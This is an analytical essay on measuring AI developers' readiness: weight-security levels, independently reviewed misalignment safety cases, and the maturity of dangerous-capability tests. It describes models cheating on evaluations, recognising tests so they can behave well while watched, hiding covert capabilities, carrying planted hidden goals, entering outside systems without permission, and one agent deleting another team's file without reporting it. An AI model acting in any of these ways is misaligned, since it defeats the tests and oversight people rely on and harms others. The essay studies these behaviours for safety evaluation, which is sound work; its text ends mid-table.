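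Anthropic no longer promises to reach SL4 on its own. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite moved SL4 from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry but did not lower existing protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that levels such as SL5 aren't currently possible. Anthropic has instead set dated goals for particular security improvements.

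Little of this has outside confirmation. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, conclude that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but that part concerns research automation rather than weight security. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Anthropic's own admissions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its security and other processes while developing its Mythos Preview model. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks at the time, but it considered its standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

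OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to place on the scale. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework lacked detailed security measures for "Critical" models, the level that matters for its acceleration threshold. OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind both contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't imply that either company endorses the draft or meets any part of it.

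According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic maintains that no frontier developer can currently stop the state attackers and insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. In *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but stressed that developers don't state this publicly. The two judgements are consistent, but Anthropic competes with the other developers and the speaker gave a personal estimate, so neither judgement can replace a test of a particular company.

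### Why an achieved level decays

A developer's security level depends on attackers' abilities as well as its own defenses. If attackers become more capable, the level can fall even though the defenses haven't changed. Comparing a developer's level in 2025 with its level in 2026 therefore requires accounting for changes in attackers' abilities.

The number of known software flaws gives some idea of how fast conditions are changing. The count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

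If a developer passed a thorough penetration test in 2025, its software presumably already contained many of the flaws recorded since then, which the testers didn't know about. Attackers now know about them, so the developer has to install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. RAND calls for "frequent" software updates at SL2 and "very frequent" ones at SL3. If twice as many flaws are discovered, a developer has to install roughly twice as many fixes to stay as secure as it was.

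Old software flaws remain dangerous on any computer where they haven't been fixed. RAND reports that between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still exploiting flaws from 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

The total number of recorded flaws may overstate the risk to a developer. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, and that share has barely changed. Most flaws are in products that a given developer doesn't use, or are too awkward to be worth an attacker's time. More discoveries can also improve security, because once somebody reports and fixes a flaw, a spy agency can no longer keep it secret for its own use. A developer that installs fixes quickly could end up safer after a year like 2026.

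The low share is only limited reassurance. The total doubled while the percentage stayed constant, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The count also includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. A state that saves an unknown flaw for one valuable target, which is the kind of attacker SL4 and SL5 address, won't appear in it. The surge is good evidence that a level needs retesting, particularly up to SL3, but it doesn't show that a well-maintained system has dropped a level.

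Attackers are also using AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). The security levels are ambiguous about which tools attackers have. For example, RAND defines the SL3 attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. If these professionals have the tools of 2024, the standard stays fixed, but many more groups can now exceed it. If they have today's tools, the standard rises every year.

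The fixed version is better for measuring a developer's progress because it separates improvements in defence from changes in the threat. An acceleration threshold needs the moving version, which is better for deciding whether a model is safe from theft because real thieves will use whatever tools they have. A developer that reports its level should therefore also state which year's attackers it assumes, for example "SL3 against 2026 attackers".

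Changes at a developer can increase its exposure even if attackers don't improve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April the company had found its exposure "growing faster than our defenses". Its newest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older controls weren't built for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

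Anthropic expects the pressure to continue. Another reason, according to ai.rud.is's summary of the August risk report, is that stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off legitimate ways to extract the model's abilities. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but not their effectiveness against future attackers. The distinction is sensible, but it means Anthropic could keep a promise to maintain ASL-3 even if attackers who now fail begin to succeed.

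Nobody has measured how fast a security level decays, so any expiry date for a test is partly arbitrary. A threshold could set the expiry at twelve months divided by the acceleration factor, so that a test would count for six months at a factor of two. This assumes that attackers' tools improve about as fast as frontier models, which is plausible when attackers use those models but may not hold for every attacker. Some events, such as opening a data centre or training a much more capable model, should trigger a new test whatever the date.

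### Scoring security

A score of "SL3" on its own leaves out too much to be useful. The scorer should publish four entries with it.

| Entry | What to record | How it affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Level claimed | The RAND level, the year of the attacker, and whether the claim covers weights, insights or both | Sets the highest possible score |
| Date last tested | When the test ended, and any major changes since | The confirmed score lapses when the test expires |
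| Tester | Who did the test, how many people, for how long, with what budget and access | Limits the confirmed score to the strongest attacker the testers could represent |
| Known exceptions | Systems, people or attackers that the protections don't cover | Lowers the score if an exception gives the relevant attacker a way in |

The indicator should have two scores, one for the level the developer claims and one for the level somebody else has confirmed. Suppose a developer claims SL4. Eight months ago, an outside team of ten finished a three-month test and failed to get the model weights. The team was about the size of an SL3 attacker, so the confirmed score can't be higher than SL3. But contractors are exempt from the rule that two people must approve access, which gives a malicious contractor an easy way in. SL3 includes protection against insiders, so the score falls to SL2. If the acceleration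 factor is two, the test result was valid for six months and expired two months ago. The published result would be "claimed SL4, no current confirmation, last confirmed SL2".

The same rules give Anthropic a provisional score. Its August 2026 description of ASL-3 covers most of the attackers in SL3 but leaves out sophisticated insiders, so a strict scorer would rate the claim SL2 with much of SL3 in place. That is close to the estimate in the FAR.AI talk. The scorer should record the six redacted caveats as unknown exceptions and withhold a confirmed score until an outside tester has seen them. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by redacting more.

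## Accepted safety cases as an indicator

Testers can check a model's security by trying to steal its weights, but no comparable test would settle whether the model is aligned. Developers instead write down why they believe a model is safe enough to use, and sometimes ask outsiders to check the reasoning. Such a document is a safety case if it gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe for a specific use. It is an accepted safety case once someone other than its author has reviewed it and found it adequate. Acceptance is attractive as a readiness indicator because it is public and dated, but its value depends on what the reviewer examined and how long ago.

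### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and stated assumptions. For a lift in an office building, the claim might be that it is safe for eight passengers. The argument is that the cables can hold far more than eight people weigh, and that a brake will grip the rails if the cables snap. The evidence is load tests on the cables and drop tests on the brake. The assumptions are that fifteen people won't squeeze in and that an engineer inspects the lift twice a year. If the building's owner cancels the inspections, the case no longer holds, even though its text hasn't changed.

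Safety cases come mainly from British industrial regulation. The nuclear industry developed an early form after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil operators had to produce them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In a safety case, the operator has to explain why its installation is safe, whereas under older rules an inspector checked the installation against a list of requirements. The safety case approach suits AI because nobody knows yet what those requirements should be.

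A safety case can have all the right parts and still fail to make anything safer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the British government, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. That hazard had been in the design for decades, and the Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the fire, should have identified it.

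Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which wrote most of it, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the result without reading BAE's reports. The case was therefore signed off without the examination that acceptance is supposed to involve.

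### Anthropic's misalignment case

The fullest argument of this kind for an AI model is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with a coverage date of 15 July. It mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. The danger is that a model with access to an organisation's systems deliberately tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

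Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, either broadly or on selected projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of its successors. It could copy itself out of the company, keep running unnoticed inside it, or undermine another AI developer or a government. Half of these concern research and model development. A developer whose research is speeding up is handing more of that work to its models, so the case is directly relevant to an acceleration threshold.

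The argument sorts misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it and by how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears so rarely that they could miss it. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop.

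Eight claims are meant to keep these factors low or to justify leaving something out. Most of the weak points listed beside them come from *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the claims one at a time.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight on purpose | In tests they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions | A model that had these abilities might hide them in the tests |
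| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour looks like an excessive effort to complete the task | Deliberately doing less than one's best is hard to detect |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, a review of the training process, and an alignment assessment | Outsiders can't easily evaluate much of this evidence |
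| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the number of steps a model would have to get right | Largely an appeal to experience |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need several attempts, monitoring would probably catch one, and staff would then respond | Anthropic overlooked real incidents during its own testing |
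| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Broadly the same safeguards, with less confidence | They would have to stop something that training and testing had missed |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic looked for other pathways and thinks the eight cover the serious possibilities | Preparing for eight known dangers says little about an unforeseen one |
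| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting it without detection is difficult, and few people would want a catastrophe | Somebody could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much greater harm |

Anthropic thinks the argument would probably still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of the remaining uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents. As Mowshowitz notes, "very low" wasn't really available. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

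The conclusion depends most on the claim about covert capabilities. Much of the evidence for the later claims is that Anthropic hasn't seen a problem, which supports them only if the model couldn't have hidden one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the covert capabilities claim did, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

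Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each of the four lines of evidence for Claim 3 would miss a hidden problem one time in three, and they fail independently, all four would miss it about 1% of the time. Adding a 10% chance that the model can fool all four at once raises that to about 11%. A fifth or sixth line of the same sort would barely reduce this risk, and reducing it further would require better evidence about covert capabilities.

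The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient matters almost as much, because low estimates for eight pathways don't limit the risk from a ninth that the modelling missed. Claim 6 matters much less. If pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, the total risk stays small even if the safeguards against it are bad.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that the rare context could be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it. He thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he had expected stronger arguments and finished the section somewhat less confident than he started. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

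### METR's October review

METR published its assessment on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the assessment as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

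METR accepted Anthropic's overall finding that the risk was low, but did not fully accept how Anthropic had reached it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Approval of a safety case's conclusion alone provides less assurance than it may seem to. A claim-by-claim argument is meant to show readers which parts could fail without undermining the rest, but doubts about the method reduce confidence that it does. Reviewers who see only one document can also judge whether the claims support the conclusion, but they have to trust the developer's account of the evidence for those claims. QinetiQ did less than this with the Nimrod safety case, since it hadn't read the reports, but even someone who had read every page would have needed to inspect the aircraft to find the hot duct.

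### A case that failed

In May, METR had been more critical of a different argument, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

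Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and problematic framing. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", a small error that matters more when there are few responses.

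The more serious gap was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before that point and contribute to the same danger. A safety case with this gap would be no use at an acceleration threshold, which is meant to identify that earlier stage. Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR also reviewed the version it expected to see and repeated the objection.

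Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had become available since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and there were no public reports of it automating a whole field. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and different framing, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

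Recording only whether a safety case was accepted or rejected can mislead readers about whether its conclusion is true. The Nimrod's adviser endorsed a case with a false conclusion, and METR rejected an argument even though it believed the conclusion.

### Grades of acceptance

A scorer therefore needs to grade the argument separately from the conclusion. Four grades are probably enough.

| Grade | What the reviewer found |
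|---|---|
| Accepted | The argument and evidence support the conclusion |
| Accepted with reservations | They support it on the whole, but some steps are weak |
| Conclusion only | The conclusion is probably right, but the developer's case doesn't establish it |
| Rejected | The conclusion is probably wrong, or nobody could judge it from the case |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of this kind, fits "accepted with reservations". After seeing unredacted material and interviewing staff, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but had one main disagreement. The case for Opus 4.6 gets the same grade, but more narrowly. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence mostly clear, but thought the reasoning was weak in places and had doubts about the alignment assessment. The May review clearly fits "conclusion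 only". A strict scorer would put the October 2025 review there too, because METR backed the rating but questioned the method behind it.

A threshold should count only the top two grades as ready. A "conclusion only" grade may be enough for deciding whether to keep using today's model, but it is a poor guide to the next one. The February conclusion held because Opus 4.6 turned out to be incapable of the dangerous work. By the time a developer reaches an acceleration threshold, its models can do a lot of that work, so incapability can no longer make up for a bad argument.

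Along with the grade, the scorer should record the level of risk that the reviewer accepted. Anthropic called the risk very low in the 2025 pilot. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By August the rating was "low". If a reviewer agreed with all of these ratings, the developer would have an unbroken run of accepted cases while the risk from its models increased. The threshold has to specify the highest acceptable rating, and someone has to define the ratings, since "low" and "very low" have no agreed boundary.

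Two cases with the same grade may not be comparable. METR (2026) laid out the Opus 4.6 case as four general claims, while the August case had eight. More claims can mean that the developer has spelled out previously unstated assumptions, so a lower grade on a more explicit argument may be progress. Publishing the grade for each claim would show this, as well as whether the reviewer's doubts concern covert capabilities or something the conclusion doesn't depend on.

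### Who has to accept, and for what

The reviewer has to be independent of the author, and should have seen the unredacted case and the evidence for the claims its conclusion depends on. An internal review, including one by the developer's own models, can improve a case but shouldn't count as acceptance. Anthropic's August report included a substantive review by Claude, which raised the same concern as Mowshowitz, that the company might have shaped the models to do well on the alignment assessment. But a review by Claude can't resolve doubts about whether Claude models can be trusted.

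Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report. A threshold should require an outside review. It should also address developers' power to veto publication, which lets them suppress unfavourable reviews and publish only favourable ones. An easy remedy is for the reviewer to announce each review when it begins. If the review has not been published six months later, the scorer records the case as not accepted.

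The scope has to name models and uses. The August misalignment case covers both internal and customer use of Mythos 5 and Model 2, and internal use matters more here. The case leaves out honest mistakes, such as sloppy code that causes unintended damage. Mowshowitz considers this a serious omission and argues that most of the harm in a recent OpenAI incident, which led to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Acceptance of the August case would provide no assurance against similar harm.

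It also covers only existing models, though it does address how they might corrupt their successors. No safety case can yet cover the future models behind Anthropic's November declaration, so a scorer can at most ask whether the developer has recently had a case accepted for its current best model and whether it can get the next case accepted in time.

### How fast a case ages

The August safety case had begun to go out of date before Anthropic published it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) and an earlier Anthropic account give the dates of several incidents that came to light after 15 July. METR (2026) evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1, within seven weeks, and its *Updates* list an evaluation of another, Opus 5.5, three weeks later.

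| Date in 2026 | Days since coverage date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 15 | Anthropic discloses three cases of its models entering outside systems without permission during tests |
| 4 August | 20 | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet |
| 1 September | 48 | METR publishes its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 September | 56 | Anthropic describes a fourth case, from January |
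| 22 September | 69 | METR publishes its evaluation of Opus 5.5 |
| 20 October | 97 | METR publishes its review of the August misalignment case |
| 9 November | 117 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic considered some of the early incidents when it settled on "low", but at publication it had not examined the transcripts from the UK institute's test. It also changed its safeguards over the summer, so the October review covered safeguards that had already changed. If progress is twice as fast as before, 97 days bring as much change as more than six months used to.

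The fourth incident also raises a problem for an older safety case. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose safety case METR reviewed in March, and nobody noticed it until August. The harm seems to have been limited, and the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Still, METR reviewed the safety case without knowing a relevant fact about the model. New evidence can undermine an acceptance even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic has revised its own judgements in this way, retroactively raising a February risk rating from "very low" to "low" in another part of the August report.

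Acceptance of a safety case should lapse when the developer uses a model outside the stated scope, including internally, when it weakens or replaces a safeguard the case relies on, or when new evidence contradicts one of the main claims. Anthropic (2025) tried the first of these rules in its pilot report, which set conditions for extending the case to later models. Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so they needed their own arguments.

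An accepted safety case should also have a time limit, in case something changes and nobody notices. As with security tests, the limit can be a fixed period divided by the acceleration factor, and six months seems reasonable here. The period has to start on the coverage date because the evidence stops there. At a factor of two, the August case would have expired on 15 October, five days before METR's review of it came out.

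Acceleration makes this problem worse unless reviews also speed up. Suppose a developer introduces a much more capable model every six months, sets the coverage date of its safety case on the same day and gets the case accepted 97 days later. An accepted case then covers the newest model a little under half the time. If the pace of progress doubles and such models arrive every three months, each acceptance comes about a week after a successor has replaced the model. The developer could get every case accepted without ever having an accepted case for the newest model it is using. The number of days from coverage date to acceptance is therefore worth tracking as a separate indicator.

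Under these rules, Anthropic's misalignment entry for early December would read "conclusion only, risk rated low, document-only review, Mythos 5 and Model 2, lapsed". METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied on much greater access but doesn't renew the entry because it concerns a different section.

### Safety or the reviewer's standards

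Whether a safety case is accepted depends on the reviewer as well as the model. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' standards of independence.

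An "accepted" verdict can be much stronger evidence from a careful reviewer than from a lenient one. Suppose 70% of the cases that developers submit are sound. A careful reviewer accepts 90% of the sound cases and 20% of the unsound ones, so an accepted case has a 91% chance of being sound. A lenient reviewer accepts 95% of the sound cases and 80% of the unsound ones, so an accepted case has only a 73% chance of being sound, barely above the 70% before review.

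METR's record is the best reply to this objection. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published the May review, which identified a miscounted survey response and a gap in the central argument. The review also gave reasons, so readers who distrust METR can judge its criticisms for themselves. An indicator that depends on a reviewer's standards can still be useful if those standards are public and stay roughly the same, as with restaurant inspections or exam marks.

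That reply is only partly convincing. METR has shown that it will criticise an argument, but in these reviews it has agreed that the risk was low or very low, which was probably right given what the models could do. The reviews don't show how METR would act if it thought a model was too dangerous and the developer had billions of dollars at stake. Whether development should stop when a reviewer refuses to accept a safety case is a separate dispute, but the prospect of a halt would add to the pressure on the reviewer.

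Testing the reviewer is a more direct check. Someone other than the developer could take a real safety case, alter a few pieces of evidence or remove a necessary step, and mix the damaged version in with genuine ones. The share of damaged cases that the reviewer accepts is an estimate of how often they accept flawed cases in general, which in the example was 20% for the careful reviewer and 80% for the lenient one. Reviewers might recognise a case they had already seen, so the test would work best on unpublished drafts. A second reviewer, funded separately and working from the same evidence, would help find kinds of flaws that the test didn't include.

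## Tests, interpretability and incident records as indicators

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from testing the model, so accepting the case means trusting the tests. Evaluation maturity is how reliably the available tests detect the dangerous capabilities and tendencies they target. A mature test separates safe models from unsafe ones, has a maximum score that models have not yet reached, and works even on a model that may recognise it as a test. An unchanged test can become less mature as models change. In 2026, newer models closed much of the remaining gap to the maximum score and got better at recognising tests.

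### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

More dangerous models should score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, but cheating can prevent this. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. The models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the system running the test. A high score could therefore come from a model that is skilled at hacking or from a mediocre one that cheats, and these call for different safeguards.

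Even without cheating, a passing test result can overstate how good a solution is. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote.

Tests of tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users, are harder to validate than tests of capabilities. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it has shown that it can. If it behaves well in a thousand tests, it may be well aligned or the tests may have missed something, and nobody has an independent answer to check the results against. To measure how often such a test misses a flaw or raises a false alarm, researchers have to run it on models that they know are flawed and on copies without the flaw.

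### Room at the top

METR's best-known measure of capability, the 50% time horizon, is an example of a test near its ceiling. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model should complete half the time. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added this model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

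The interval is wide because few of the tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the same problem in March for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of about 12 hours had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview fits inside that one. The comparison between the two models is a bit more precise than this suggests because, as METR (2026) points out, models' results are correlated. But the test could no longer measure with much confidence how far the newer model had advanced.

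Tests are awkward indicators for an acceleration threshold because faster progress makes them too easy sooner. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, according to Cotra. At that rate, making a test's tasks ten times as long would keep it useful for just under two more years, or just under one if progress were twice as fast. Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each task to measure how long it takes. A 160-hour task takes each of them four weeks of full-time work.

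METR has started to replace the old tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

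That result matters for the readiness margin because s, the speed-up in safeguard work, may still be close to 1 for designing tests. If so, models will outgrow tests faster as they improve, while people will still design replacements at about the old speed.

The share of a test's tasks that the best model still fails is a simple indicator of how much more progress the test can measure. A scorer should report it separately for each kind of work. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so the best model can pass nearly all of a test in one domain while a similar test in another remains useful for years.

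### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test is over. For *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. METR writes in its summary that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap.

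A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If its successor recognises 90% of them but otherwise behaves the same way, the measured rate is 1%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement even though the rate in real use is still 10%.

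A falling rate of misbehaviour is good evidence only if the model's recognition of tests isn't rising at the same time, so a scorer should publish both rates. In principle, a scorer can measure recognition by giving the model an equal mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and counting how often it sorts them correctly. A model that can't tell them apart will score about 50%, but so will a model that hides its ability to do so.

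### Interpretability and planted flaws

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help measure safety readiness because it doesn't rely only on how the model behaves during tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal included no numbers, so someone has to define "reliably" and "most".

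Blind audits come closest to measuring how well investigators can detect a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed error was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

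Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The successful teams also used behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger version of the exercise. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The benchmark compares sets of tools by how many of the planted behaviours an AI investigator finds with each set. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model from outside. Some tools that worked well in isolation helped little when the investigator used them in a full audit. The success rate also varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour, which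 is a worry because nobody knows how a flaw would arise naturally.

With 2027 less than a month away, interpretability is still well short of reliably detecting most problems. It has been more useful for checking how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. The size of the increase gives a rough idea of how much recognition had improved the model's results.

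For a threshold, the best indicator of interpretability progress is the share of planted flaws that auditors find, reported with their false alarms on clean copies of the model and the share they find without the interpretability tools. If the tools make no difference, a high success rate is evidence of good auditing but not of interpretability progress. An outside organisation can easily check the indicator by planting the flaw and keeping it secret until the audit is over. Comparing results over time is harder. Planting the same flaws in each new model would help, but only if the auditors don't learn what to look for.

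### The safetywashing check

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these scores measure anything other than general capability. For each model in a large group of language models, they combined results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

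The calculation uses ranks. If n models have no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where d is the difference between a model's rank for capability and its rank for safety. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9 and the safety score contains little that the capability score doesn't. If the safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is only 0.3.

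Scores on several well-known benchmarks closely followed model capability, including those on ETHICS, which covers moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less closely. A developer that advertises a higher TruthfulQA score as safety progress may only have built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

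A safety score that correlates highly with general capability would have risen even if the developer had done no safety work, so it can't show whether safety work is keeping pace. The property it measures can still matter, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. A low correlation isn't enough to make a score a good indicator, because a random number would also have one. The correlation check can rule out an indicator, but another test, such as one with planted flaws, is needed to show that the remaining ones detect anything.

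Some later measures separate safety from capability. The MASK benchmark (2025) measures honesty apart from knowledge by establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how often models try to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. It reports no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more.

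That is encouraging for cheating rates as an indicator, but AISI tested only five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. With five models, even a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. A sample that small can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

An experiment gives better evidence than a correlation because researchers can change safety and see whether capability changes too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The AI researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a smaller model. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures while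 largely preserving general capability. The gains carried over to a benchmark the AI researchers hadn't trained on and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So s may be well above 1 for failures that a benchmark already measures. This fits with METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful evaluation. AI seems much better at improving a score than at working out what the score should measure. A developer that reported one speed-up for all its alignment work would hide the slower progress on the second task.

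### Cheating rates

Cheating, or reward hacking, means reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task doesn't allow. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models. The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

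| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
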